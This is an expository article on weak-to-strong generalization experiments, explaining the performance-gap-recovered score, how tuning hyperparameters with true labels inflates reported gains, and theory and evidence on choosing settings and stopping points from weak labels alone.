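# How Much Weak-to-Strong Gains Shrink When Hyperparameters Are Tuned Without True Labels

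## How weak-to-strong experiments are scored and tuned

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns a task from a less capable model's answers and ends up better at the task than that model. A team at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023 as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expected later, when people would have to train AI systems whose work they could not check. Each experiment is scored by how much of the performance gap between the two models the training closes.

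Researchers should train the more capable model without using the correct answers. But they nearly always have the answers, because their datasets include them, and nothing stops them from using the answers to pick a learning rate or decide when to end training. A score obtained that way may be higher than anyone could get without the answers. How much higher, and for which methods, depends on how the experiment works and which decisions the answers can influence.

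### The three models

The method comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers create a weak supervisor by finetuning a small pretrained model, which means training it further on a particular task, with the correct answers from the dataset (the true labels, or ground truth). They run the supervisor on examples it has not seen and keep its predictions, including the errors, as weak labels. They then finetune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on only these weak labels. Finally, they finetune another copy of the larger model on true labels. This strong ceiling represents how well the student could have done with perfect supervision. The researchers score all three models on the same test using true labels.

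Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets that they turned into yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles, and on reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. Later work has mostly used the same method. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lists the same three steps, and Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, follow them with openly available Llama and Qwen models on preference data.

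The weak labels have to come from examples outside the weak supervisor's own training data, otherwise they would be unrealistically good. Burns and colleagues therefore split each language dataset in half, train the supervisor on one half and have it label the other. The bookkeeping is clearest in EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, a post by the interpretability team of that open-source research group, which divides each dataset into four parts:

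| Part of the dataset | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training set | True | Train the weak supervisor |
| Strong training set | Weak | Train the strong student |
| Validation set | Weak | Decide when to stop training the student |
| Test set | True | Score every model |

The validation set here has weak labels instead of the true labels it would have in ordinary machine learning. A supervisor who had only weak labels for training would also have only weak labels for validation.

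Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can beat its supervisor because a large pretrained model already represents much of what the task requires, so the labels only need to indicate which task to perform. But the student can also learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and if it imitated the supervisor perfectly, it would get the same score.

In the analogy, people are the weak supervisor. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, contrasts ordinary training, where humans supervise systems less capable than themselves, with a future where they supervise more capable ones. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, its human supervisors may be unable to tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. They could still give judgments, but some would be wrong. Without true labels, they would have no strong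 ceiling to compare with and no reliable test set. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and allow themselves true labels for science and evaluation. That seems fair for measuring a method but harder to defend for tuning one, because future users won't have true labels to find its settings.

### Performance gap recovered

The standard score is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

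If the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling. Its PGR is therefore 0.5, which many papers write as 50%. PGR is 0 when the student matches its supervisor, 1 when it matches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than its supervisor.

Dividing by the gap puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, but it also magnifies small differences when the two models are close. One point of student accuracy changes PGR by 5 percentage points when the gap is 20 points, and by 33 when the gap is 3 points.

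Published tables contain much smaller gaps than that. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters supervises one with 13 billion on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The supervisor solves 5.8% of the problems and the ceiling 7.4%, a gap of 1.6 points. Naive finetuning (training on the weak labels with the ordinary loss) brings the student to 6.2%, and filtering out unreliable weak labels brings it to 6.5%. That 0.3-point gain raises PGR from 0.24 to 0.43. With a different pair of models, the gap on GSM8K is one point, so a student that scores 2.4 points below its supervisor gets a PGR of −2.4. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the second pair's supervisor scores 89.4% and its ceiling 89.1%. The gap is negative, which makes PGR meaningless, and the table leaves it blank.

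Le and colleagues report the most extreme figures, including a PGR of 1537.5% for one student on a safety dataset. Their table implies that the gap there was about 0.08 percentage points and that the student gained a little over one point. They warn that the ratio is unreliable when the gap is small, and they report the accuracy gain alongside it.

Other teams have avoided the problem through their choice of datasets, models or metrics. EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which all three models were nearly perfect. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project on Anthropic's alignment blog, chose their two models partly because the performance gap between them was substantial. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports test accuracy instead of PGR in its main text. When tuning changes PGR, the change is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the gap.

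PGR also depends on how well the researchers trained the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student 70%, a poor learning rate that lowers the ceiling from 80% to 75% raises PGR from 0.50 to 0.67 without any improvement in the student. Results in which a student beats its ceiling therefore deserve some suspicion. In two of the Llama experiments that Le and colleagues ran on safety data, naive finetuning alone gave PGRs of 123% and 146%, with gaps of roughly 2.5 and 3.4 points. The weak labels may have been better training data than the true ones, since they include probabilities and the true labels give only the answer. Or the ceiling's settings may have suited it less well, which could produce the same PGRs.

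Burns and colleagues found that students did better at reward modeling after an extra round of training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels. Because the extra round would have helped any model, they also gave it to the ceiling model and computed PGR against the improved ceiling.

### What there is to tune

Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run that researchers must choose. One is the learning rate, which controls how far the model's weights move in response to each batch of examples. Another is the number of epochs, or full passes through the training data. Early stopping means ending the run, or going back to a saved copy of the model, at the point where the score on held-out data was best. The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and when it is a sum of several terms, a loss weight sets how much one of them counts.

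Naive finetuning has only the ordinary settings. Many of the proposed improvements add their own, and the best known of these is the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues designed to let a student disagree with its supervisor:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

The symbols, for a yes-or-no question:

- f is the probability of "yes" that the student currently predicts.
- f_w is the weak supervisor's probability of "yes" for the same question, in other words the weak label.
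- f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. It is 1 when f is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.
- CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. For a prediction f and a target q it equals −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f), which is smallest when f equals q.
- α is the loss weight, between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula reduces to naive finetuning, and at 1 the weak labels drop out.

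The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with the target (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the supervisor gives it 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5, so f̂ is 1. Naive finetuning pulls the student toward 0.3 and would eventually change its answer to "no". With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, which lowers the student's probability but keeps its answer at "yes". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.825, so training slightly raises the student's probability of "yes" even though the supervisor's answer is "no".

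When the student and supervisor disagree, a large α reinforces the student's answer, which is what the researchers want if the student is right but entrenches the mistake if it is wrong. The best α therefore depends on how often the student is right in these disagreements, and measuring that requires true labels.

Burns and colleagues set α to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest, raising it from zero over the first fifth of training. They adjusted the threshold for each batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions rounded to 1. Half was the right proportion because they had already balanced the datasets to make "yes" and "no" about equally common. Balancing a dataset requires true labels, but this leak of label information is probably minor. The threshold rule made little difference in most of their experiments, and they suggest estimating the proportion from the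 weak model's predictions when the data are not balanced.

### Where true labels can influence the student

Some uses of true labels belong to the design. The weak supervisor learns from them, and the final test needs them. The ceiling learns from them as well, and since it exists only for comparison, researchers may tune it on true labels as thoroughly as they like. In fact they should, given what a poor ceiling does to PGR. The student is a different matter, and true labels can reach it by several routes:

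- Through the stopping point. A researcher who tracks the student's test accuracy during training and keeps the best version has let the answer key choose the model. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and report it separately, as a sign of what better stopping might achieve.
- Through the settings. The same thing happens when someone tries several learning rates, numbers of epochs or values of α and keeps whichever gives the highest true accuracy.
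- Through the training data. One comparison in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* keeps only those weak solutions whose final answer is correct, and the paper marks it as impossible in a real weak-to-strong setting. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as supervisor, the student then scored 54.2%, against 53.7% for the paper's own method, which does not need the answers, and 42.4% for training on all the weak solutions.
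- Through the random seed. Two runs with identical settings come out differently because of chance elements such as the order of the examples, which the seed determines. The AI agents that Wen and colleagues set to work on the problem sometimes trained with many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation.
- Through the choice of method. A team that tests ten ideas and publishes the one with the highest PGR has selected on true labels, even if every idea ran with settings that nobody touched.

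The last way true labels can influence results is the hardest to prevent, because researchers have to check whether a method works while they develop it. Burns and colleagues disclose that they scored students against ground truth many times while refining their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language datasets out of development. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times, and conclude that their test set was essentially a validation set.

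Researchers mostly use three tuning rules. In oracle tuning, they choose settings or a stopping point by performance on true labels. In weak-label tuning, they choose by agreement with held-out weak labels, as EleutherAI does with its validation set. A real supervisor could use this rule, but it can lead to poor choices because copying the supervisor's errors increases a student's agreement with the weak labels. With fixed defaults, researchers decide the settings beforehand and do not adjust them to the task.

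Burns and colleagues mixed these rules in one paper. On the language tasks, they used agreement with weak labels to decide when to stop training the students, but they trained for a fixed five epochs on chess and one on reward modeling. They tuned their methods' other settings on smaller models and eight of the language datasets, then kept them fixed for GPT-4 and the remaining datasets.

The quantity of interest is the oracle advantage: a method's PGR under oracle tuning minus its PGR under weak-label tuning or fixed defaults. If the supervisor and the ceiling are the same on both sides, the supervisor's score cancels out of the subtraction:

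oracle advantage = (student accuracy with oracle tuning − student accuracy without it) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

PGR still divides by a gap that can be small. If a student loses two points of accuracy when it is tuned without true labels, its PGR falls by 10 percentage points if the gap is 20 points, and by 67 if the gap is 3. The measured advantage of oracle tuning also depends on the baseline. Default hyperparameters may happen to suit a task on which weak labels select poor ones, or the reverse, so the advantage over defaults may differ from the advantage over tuning with weak labels.

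Reporting the highest of many noisy test scores also inflates the figure, even if all the settings are equally good. On a test of 1,000 questions with accuracy near 70%, the standard error of one score is about 1.4 points, or 7 percentage points of PGR when the gap is 20 points. Burns and colleagues note that their best-checkpoint accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason. Choosing settings on one set of true labels and scoring them on another removes this bias, but the score still includes the benefit of tuning with true labels.

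## Theory: when weak labels choose the wrong settings

Weak-label tuning would rank a perfect copy of the supervisor above every other student, even though the copy's PGR is 0. Real students are imperfect copies, and among them higher agreement with the supervisor can go with either higher or lower accuracy. On yes-or-no tasks, a little algebra shows which to expect.

### Agreement and accuracy

Let a be the supervisor's accuracy. The test questions then fall into two groups: a share a that the supervisor gets right, and a share 1 − a that it gets wrong. Two rates describe the student:

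- q_c is how often the student gives the supervisor's answer when that answer is correct.
- q_e is how often the student gives the supervisor's answer when that answer is an error.

In the first group, a student that agrees with its supervisor is right. In the second group it is right only when it disagrees, because there are just two possible answers. Therefore:

student accuracy = a · q_c + (1 − a) · (1 − q_e)

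agreement = a · q_c + (1 − a) · q_e

The first terms are identical. The second terms move in opposite directions, since each copied error adds to agreement exactly what it takes from accuracy. Now compare two settings, and write Δq_c and Δq_e for the differences between their rates. Accuracy differs by a · Δq_c − (1 − a) · Δq_e, and agreement by a · Δq_c + (1 − a) · Δq_e. These have opposite signs, which means weak labels rank the two settings the wrong way round, exactly when

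(1 − a) · |Δq_e| > a · |Δq_c|

In the typical case, a setting makes the student fit the weak labels more closely, so both rates go up. Tuning on weak labels selects that setting even if most of the improvement in fit comes from copying the labels' errors.

In an invented example, the supervisor's accuracy is 0.70 and the ceiling's is 0.85. Setting B trains the student longer than setting A does, and setting C stops training too soon.

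| Setting | q_c | q_e | Agreement | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.824 | 0.764 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.905 | 0.725 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.07 |

Compared with A, the student under B copies correct answers 3 points more often, which adds 2.1 points to both agreement and accuracy. It also copies errors 20 points more often, which adds 6 points to agreement and subtracts 6 from accuracy. Tuning on weak labels therefore selects B, while tuning on true labels selects A, so the oracle advantage is 0.26. Tuning on weak labels correctly rules out C, where the student has barely learned the task, but it is a poor way to detect a student that has gone on to learn its supervisor's mistakes.

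How easily this goes wrong depends on the supervisor. When a is 0.70, a one-point change in q_c balances a change of 2.3 points in q_e. At 0.90 it balances 9 points, and at 0.60 only 1.5. For the same changes in the student's behavior, then, agreement is least trustworthy when the supervisor is weakest. (With more than two possible answers, a student can reject a wrong answer and still pick another wrong one, so the accuracy formula becomes an upper limit.)

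Subtracting the two formulas gives agreement − accuracy = (1 − a)(2q_e − 1). Researchers can observe agreement but not q_e, because finding q_e requires true labels on questions that the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues had those labels. With naive finetuning, they found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student copies some errors. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on the questions where the supervisor was wrong. In a handful of its most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, so by the formula those students repeated fewer than half of their supervisor's errors.

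Choosing α by agreement with the weak labels will tend to push it toward 0, because the confidence loss encourages disagreement with those labels. Choosing a student by agreement would similarly tend to favor smaller students. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor, especially on its errors, even though they also recovered more of the gap on the language tasks.

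### Random errors

There is one case where weak labels rank settings correctly. Suppose the supervisor's errors fall on questions at random, unrelated to anything a student could learn from the questions. The student is then equally likely to be right in both groups. If its accuracy is s, then q_c = s and q_e = 1 − s, and

agreement = a · s + (1 − a) · (1 − s) = (2a − 1) · s + (1 − a)

If the supervisor does better than chance, agreement rises linearly with accuracy, so the setting with the highest agreement is also the most accurate. But differences in agreement are smaller than differences in accuracy. When the supervisor's accuracy a is 0.70, the slope is 0.4, so a 5-point difference in accuracy becomes a 2-point difference in agreement. Detecting that difference as reliably as with true labels takes about six times as many questions.

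Research on noisy labels, meaning labels with errors from any source, has produced the same formula. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, extend it to any number of classes, provided that every wrong label is equally likely. When they trained a network on images of handwritten digits with 36% of the labels randomly changed, its accuracy on noisy and true labels followed the predicted line almost perfectly. They also prove that this is the only kind of noise under which choosing by noisy labels is guaranteed to find the best model for every set of models and every dataset.

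In one example, Toner and Storkey trained decision trees on data in which 42% of the labels had been switched between particular pairs of classes, and used noisy validation labels to choose the tree's depth. The chosen depth was 18% less accurate than the best one. But neural networks trained on the same data reached their highest noisy and true accuracy at almost the same point in training. Across ten noisy image datasets and six loss functions, stopping by noisy labels matched or beat stopping by true labels in 93% of cases, which Toner and Storkey say their theory doesn't explain. Their test for a match is lenient, since it counts any overlap in error ranges. In one case that passed, stopping by noisy labels averaged 54% accuracy with a spread of 28 points, against 75% for true labels. Still, most of the pairs are close. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with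 Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) offers some theoretical support, proving that noisy validation data are reliable for tuning and early stopping if the chance of a label error depends only on the true class.

This optimism isn't justified for weak-to-strong experiments. Toner and Storkey assume throughout that for every input, the correct label is still the most likely one after the noise. A crowd of annotators might satisfy this assumption, since most of them get most images right, but a weak supervisor doesn't, because it is a single fixed model and the most likely weak label is wrong on every question it gets wrong. The two stopping rules performed identically until Toner and Storkey raised the noise past the point where their assumption fails, and then their performance diverged immediately. Chen and colleagues' condition fails too, because a small model's errors depend on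 the question and cluster on those that are hard for it.

### Errors that a student can learn

In practice, the effect of the supervisor's errors depends on whether the student can predict them. Errors that follow a fixed rule are harmless if the student can't learn the rule from its data, because they are then effectively random for the student. Burns and colleagues tested this by holding the number of errors constant and changing which examples had them.

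Their simplest experiment uses a dataset of science questions and linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal features of a large, fixed model. The supervisor is a probe that sees only some of the features, and the student sees all of them, so it can reproduce anything the supervisor does. The student was barely more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were correct. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of randomly flipped labels, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to one supervisor's labels. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor's original labels, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the learnable ones.

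They tried the same idea with full language models, using several artificial error patterns that each matched the real supervisor's error rate. The wrong labels went to the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the questions on which the strong ceiling was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. PGR varied greatly between patterns.

The course of training also varied with the type of error. With a real weak supervisor, students often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. This happened much sooner when the errors fell on the longest prompts, which is an easy pattern to learn. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout. The best stopping point therefore depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number, so it can't be determined from the supervisor's accuracy alone.

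In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked the model for its own. A student could match its weak labels by copying them from the prompt. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with naive finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The confidence-loss average has an uncertainty of 0.108, so it is hard to distinguish from zero, though the confidence loss did help on several tasks. A student that copies the verdict would score nearly 100% on agreement with held-out weak labels, as long as the held-out prompts also contained the verdict.

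These experiments help separate two things that people call overfitting. A student can memorize particular wrong labels, which doesn't help it on new questions, so testing it on held-out weak labels will reveal the problem. Or it can learn the rule behind the errors and repeat them on new questions, where it scores better for doing so because the held-out labels contain the same errors. Only memorization is possible when errors are random, which is probably part of why noisy validation works so well in the image experiments and may not in weak-to-strong ones. More weakly labeled data won't stop a student from learning the rule behind the errors. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, naive finetuning should lead the student to imitate its weak supervisor perfectly.

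They worry that future models will more easily imitate their supervisors' mistakes. Little in the training of today's large models teaches them how small models make mistakes, but they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may predict human mistakes very well. If so, tuning on human judgments would be less reliable than current experiments suggest.

### The misfit theorem

If agreement can reward the wrong students, perhaps researchers should look for disagreement. A theorem from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appears to recommend that. It applies to tasks where the answer is a number, with error measured as the average squared difference from the true value. They define misfit as the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the supervisor's, and prove that

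student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

So the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount that it fails to copy. Four assumptions lie behind this:

- Both training and scoring use squared error.
- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two of them also belongs to the set. This holds when training adjusts only the final linear layer of a network.
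- The student ends up at the function in the set that fits the weak labels best.
- The true function is also in the set.

The proof treats each function as a point and the squared difference between two functions as a squared distance. Training moves the student to the point of the convex set nearest to the supervisor. The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving toward the truth. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, and rearranging gives the inequality. A second theorem allows the truth to lie slightly outside the set and the training sample to be finite, but adds some error terms. In experiments on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain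 was close to the misfit.

Tuning for high misfit can choose a poor setting, as the invented example shows. On yes-or-no tasks, the student's total disagreement with its supervisor is D_e + D_c, where D_e is disagreement when the supervisor is wrong and D_c is disagreement when it is right. The student's gain over the supervisor is D_e − D_c. Setting A has D_e = 0.120 and D_c = 0.056, for a gain of 0.064. Setting C has the most disagreement of any setting, but its gain is only 0.010, because D_e = 0.150 and D_c = 0.140.

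The theorem's third assumption rules out students like C, since a student that stops early hasn't found the best fit to the weak labels. The same assumption makes the theorem nearly useless for tuning. Given one set of functions and one set of weak labels, there is only one best fit. Learning rates, numbers of epochs and stopping points matter because they leave the student with a function other than the best fit, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't cover classification, as Charikar and colleagues say, and most weak-to-strong experiments use classification tasks.

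They do propose one way to use misfit to choose between students trained by different supervisors. The rule subtracts each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and picks the student with the lowest result. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, it picked the best of eight students and ranked the others roughly in order. However, measuring each supervisor's error requires true labels. If all the candidates have the same supervisor, that error is the same for each, so the rule simply picks the student with the highest misfit.

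Without true labels, a researcher can't tell from misfit alone whether the student has gained or lost accuracy. In a further experiment, Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, and misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same thing happened with the usual roles when they pretrained both models on little data, because the larger model had learned the poorer representation.

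### Stopping times

Theory is most developed for the number of training steps. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes networks with one layer of fixed random features and one trained layer on top. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and learns as well as its size permits. The student, which has infinitely many neurons, then trains on the supervisor's outputs.

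The student starts at zero and learns the supervisor's function one component at a time, from simple to complicated. Its error is the sum of a part due to what it hasn't yet learned of the target, which shrinks with time, and a part due to the supervisor's mistakes, which grows. There is a good time to stop partway through training. If training continues indefinitely, the student becomes identical to the supervisor.

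In this model, tuning on weak labels removes the entire gain. The formula for the student's progress implies that the student keeps getting closer to the supervisor, on new inputs as well as old ones. A researcher checking held-out weak labels would therefore never see a reason to stop training, and the PGR would end at 0. With true labels, the researcher could see when to stop, and the benefit can be large. Oliveira and Paquette prove that, with the target's size set to 1, the student's error can never be less than the square of the supervisor's. They also prove that for targets with a single level of complexity, stopping at the right time brings the error close to that limit, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could train a student with an error of around 0.01.

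The right stopping time depends on the target. If the inputs have d dimensions, the time needed to learn a component of degree k (roughly, the degree of the polynomial needed to describe it) grows like d^(k+1). At 100 dimensions, a component of degree four takes about 10,000 times as long as one of degree two. A target that contains both may have no stopping time that achieves the full improvement. In one case that Oliveira and Paquette work out, the student starts copying the supervisor's errors on the large simple component while it is still learning the small complicated one.

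In Oliveira and Paquette's analysis, if the supervisor is large enough to learn every part of the target, a wide range of stopping times give a substantial gain. Someone without true labels may therefore be able to choose a stopping time from a rough idea of the target's complexity. If the supervisor can't learn part of the target, even the best stopping time reduces the error by at most a constant factor. These results rely on an approximation that they haven't proved for these networks, although their simulations match it closely.

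Oh, Song and Yun (2025) get closer to real training in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, where the student learns its own features from a finite set of examples. Each artificial input contains noise and two signals that indicate its class. Some inputs have two easy signals, some have two hard ones, and some have one of each. The supervisor is a linear network, which can use the easy signals but has to guess when both are hard. The student can learn both kinds, and it learns the hard signals from the mixed inputs, which the supervisor labels correctly using the easy signal.

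They prove that when weak labels are plentiful, a good stopping time exists. At that moment the student gives the true answer for every training example, including all those with wrong weak labels, and its error on new examples is close to zero. The proof puts this moment no later than a constant times

m / (η · (2p_e + p_b) · ‖μ‖²)

The researcher chooses m, the student's number of filters, and η, the learning rate. The other quantities are properties of the data: p_e is the share of inputs with only easy signals, p_b is the share with one easy and one hard signal, and ‖μ‖ is the strength of the easy signal. Nobody knows these three values for a real dataset, and the theorem does not specify the constant, so it establishes that a good time to stop training exists without giving a way to find it.

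In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%. With 20,000 weak labels, the student reached near-perfect test accuracy early on, then got worse as it fitted the weak labels more closely. With 2,000, it did better than the supervisor even after fitting the labels completely, so stopping early was unnecessary. With 75, it fitted the labels perfectly and ended up no better than the supervisor. They observed the late decline but haven't proved it. Their explanation is that once the student has learned the correctly labeled examples, those examples hardly affect its training any more, and the mislabeled ones dominate.

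Fixed defaults can have the same problem. On a modified set of handwritten digits, Oh and colleagues trained every student for 300 epochs and changed only the number of weak labels. On average, the student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points above it with 1,000, and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. The results vary a lot between runs, but they suggest that an epoch count that suits one dataset may suit a larger one less well.

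At the good stopping time in their theorem, the student is right about everything, so its agreement with its training labels equals the supervisor's accuracy. A researcher who knew the supervisor's accuracy still couldn't reliably find this time by stopping when agreement reached that level, because other students reach it too. Setting C in the example has an agreement of 0.71, almost exactly its supervisor's accuracy, and is the worst of the three settings.

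In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a student whose pretraining has narrowed down where to look for the relevant feature, and calculate how many training steps the student needs to find it. That number depends on the dimension of the narrower space and on the desired accuracy, which the supervisor's errors limit. A researcher would also have to know or guess these. Awano and Suzuki also prove that after those steps the student still has the features it uses for other tasks, and they offer this as a justification for early stopping. But they prove nothing about what happens if training continues, so their result can't show how much harm stopping at the wrong time does.

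Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, consider a student that learns from a mixture of biased weak labels for the new task and data from its original one, with a loss weight setting the balance between them. They prove that the student generally learns the wrong function however much data it has. Changing the weight doesn't usually fix this, because both sources are biased. Under their assumptions, part of the gap remains even with oracle tuning, so that part doesn't count toward the oracle advantage.

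### Luck in the best score

The calculations so far leave out the luck that inflates the highest of several test scores. This inflation shrinks as the test set grows, unlike the bias in weak labels, which stays the same however many labels there are.

Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 75%, and their scores on a test of 1,000 questions have independent errors. Each score has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are approximately normal, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above 75%. The winning setting will therefore look about 2.1 points better than it is, on average, even though it is no better than the other nine. The table gives the average overstatement in percentage points for other numbers of settings and a larger test.

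| Equally good settings tried | 1,000 test questions | 10,000 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 1.4 |

Trying more settings adds less and less, and making the test ten times larger cuts the overstatement by about two thirds.

The real effect is smaller, because researchers score all their settings on the same questions. If the test happens to be easy, every setting scores higher, so none gains an advantage. A setting can win by luck only on questions where the settings give different answers. Two independent students with 75% accuracy would differ on 37.5% of yes-or-no questions, but versions of one model trained on the same weak labels will usually differ on far fewer. If each pair differs on 10%, the overstatement for ten settings falls from 2.1 points to about 1.1. Copies saved at neighboring points in one training run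 are even more alike, so choosing the best of 100 such copies involves much less luck than the table suggests.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) documents the same effect in image classification, where researchers have reused popular test sets for years. Models in this field are very similar, and both theory and experiments show that this similarity lets a test set withstand more reuse.

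Tuning on test labels and reporting the winning score inflates the measured oracle advantage, because that score includes luck. Tuning on separate weak labels may select a worse student, but it doesn't inflate that student's test score. With the 15-point gap in the invented example, 2.1 points of luck would add 0.14 to PGR and 1.1 points would add 0.07, compared with a real difference of 0.26 between settings A and B.

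## The original study's comparison of stopping rules

In theory, choosing a stopping point with weak labels can lose much of a student's gain. Burns and colleagues measured this loss on real language models. They tracked their students' true accuracy throughout training, then compared the student at the end of a run with the checkpoints they would have chosen using held-out weak labels and using true labels. On the language tasks, choosing with true labels gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than choosing with weak labels.

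What this means for the paper's published results depends on how the researchers trained and tuned those students.

### Training rules for the three tasks

Each kind of task had its own training schedule:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training data | Half of each of 22 datasets | 50,000 puzzles | Half of the available comparisons |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
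| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Stopping rule | Best accuracy against held-out weak labels | None, train to the end | None, train to the end |

None of the three rules uses true labels to decide when to stop.

True labels could still have influenced the schedules themselves. Burns and colleagues don't explain how they chose two, five and one epochs. They also don't explain the epoch counts in a smaller experiment on images, in which AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, supervised two newer vision networks. One student trained for 20 epochs and had a PGR of 58%, and the other trained for 5 and had a PGR of 42%. Choosing any of these epoch counts by looking at true accuracy would be oracle tuning, while counts set beforehand would be fixed defaults.

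The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the language tasks. According to the appendix, the students were stopped early based on weak labels, but a passage on how often students copy their supervisors describes them as trained without early stopping. That passage may refer to separate runs. The discrepancy matters little here because neither version uses true labels.

### True labels during development

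The paper's two accounts of its held-out data don't quite match. In a footnote, the researchers say they held out "about half" of the language tasks, along with GPT-4. But in the appendix, they say they tuned on only 8 of the 22 datasets, which leaves 14, or 64%. Both statements could be true if the researchers looked at results on a few more datasets without tuning on them, or "about half" may be loose wording.

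Either way, a future supervisor could copy this procedure by choosing settings on tasks where they know the answers, then applying them to harder tasks where they don't. GPT-4's results on the 14 remaining datasets are the closest the paper comes to testing this, but the headline medians cover all 22 datasets, and the paper gives no separate median for the 14.

In the confidence loss, Burns and colleagues raised α gradually over the first 20% of training, probably because a student's own predictions are little better than guesses before it has learned the task. They used a higher value for the largest students (0.75) than for the rest (0.5), but don't say why. If they didn't use GPT-4 for tuning, the higher value must come from a trend among smaller models or from a judgment that more capable students deserve more trust. Either way, they didn't fit α to individual datasets, which someone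 with true labels could have done.

The code that Burns and colleagues released differs from the paper in several ways, as its instructions warn:

- α defaults to 0.5 for every student, whatever its size.
- The warm-up covers the first 10% of training, and it isn't a full ramp. α climbs from 0 to 0.05 and then jumps to 0.5.
- The threshold for rounding the student's predictions comes from the average weak label in each batch, so the code doesn't assume that half the true answers are "yes".
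- Students train for two epochs and the code reports their final accuracy, with no early stopping.

Anyone who runs this code unchanged therefore uses fixed defaults, even on tasks where the paper used weak-label tuning. The researchers say the code gives qualitatively similar results with several random seeds and large gaps between the models.

### What oracle stopping added

Burns and colleagues report these gains from oracle stopping, in percentage points of PGR:

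| Task and loss | Pairs of models | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, naive finetuning | All | End of training | About 15 |
| Language, naive finetuning | All | Weak-label stopping | About 10 |
| Language, naive finetuning | Large gaps only | Weak-label stopping | About 15 |
| Language, confidence loss | Large gaps only | Weak-label stopping | About 5 |
| Reward modeling, naive finetuning | All | End of training | About 5 |

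The figures for all pairs come from median PGRs across every combination of supervisor and student (and, for language, every dataset). If oracle stopping is 15 points better than the end of training and 10 points better than weak-label stopping, then weak-label stopping is about 5 points better than the end of training. A researcher who has only weak labels should use them to decide when to stop, but will get only about a third of the gain from oracle stopping.

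The penalty for not having true labels rises to about 15 points when the student is much more capable than its supervisor. Weak-to-strong experiments are meant to imitate this situation, so the larger figure is arguably more relevant. The 15-point figure also suggests that the penalty is below 10 points for models closer in size.

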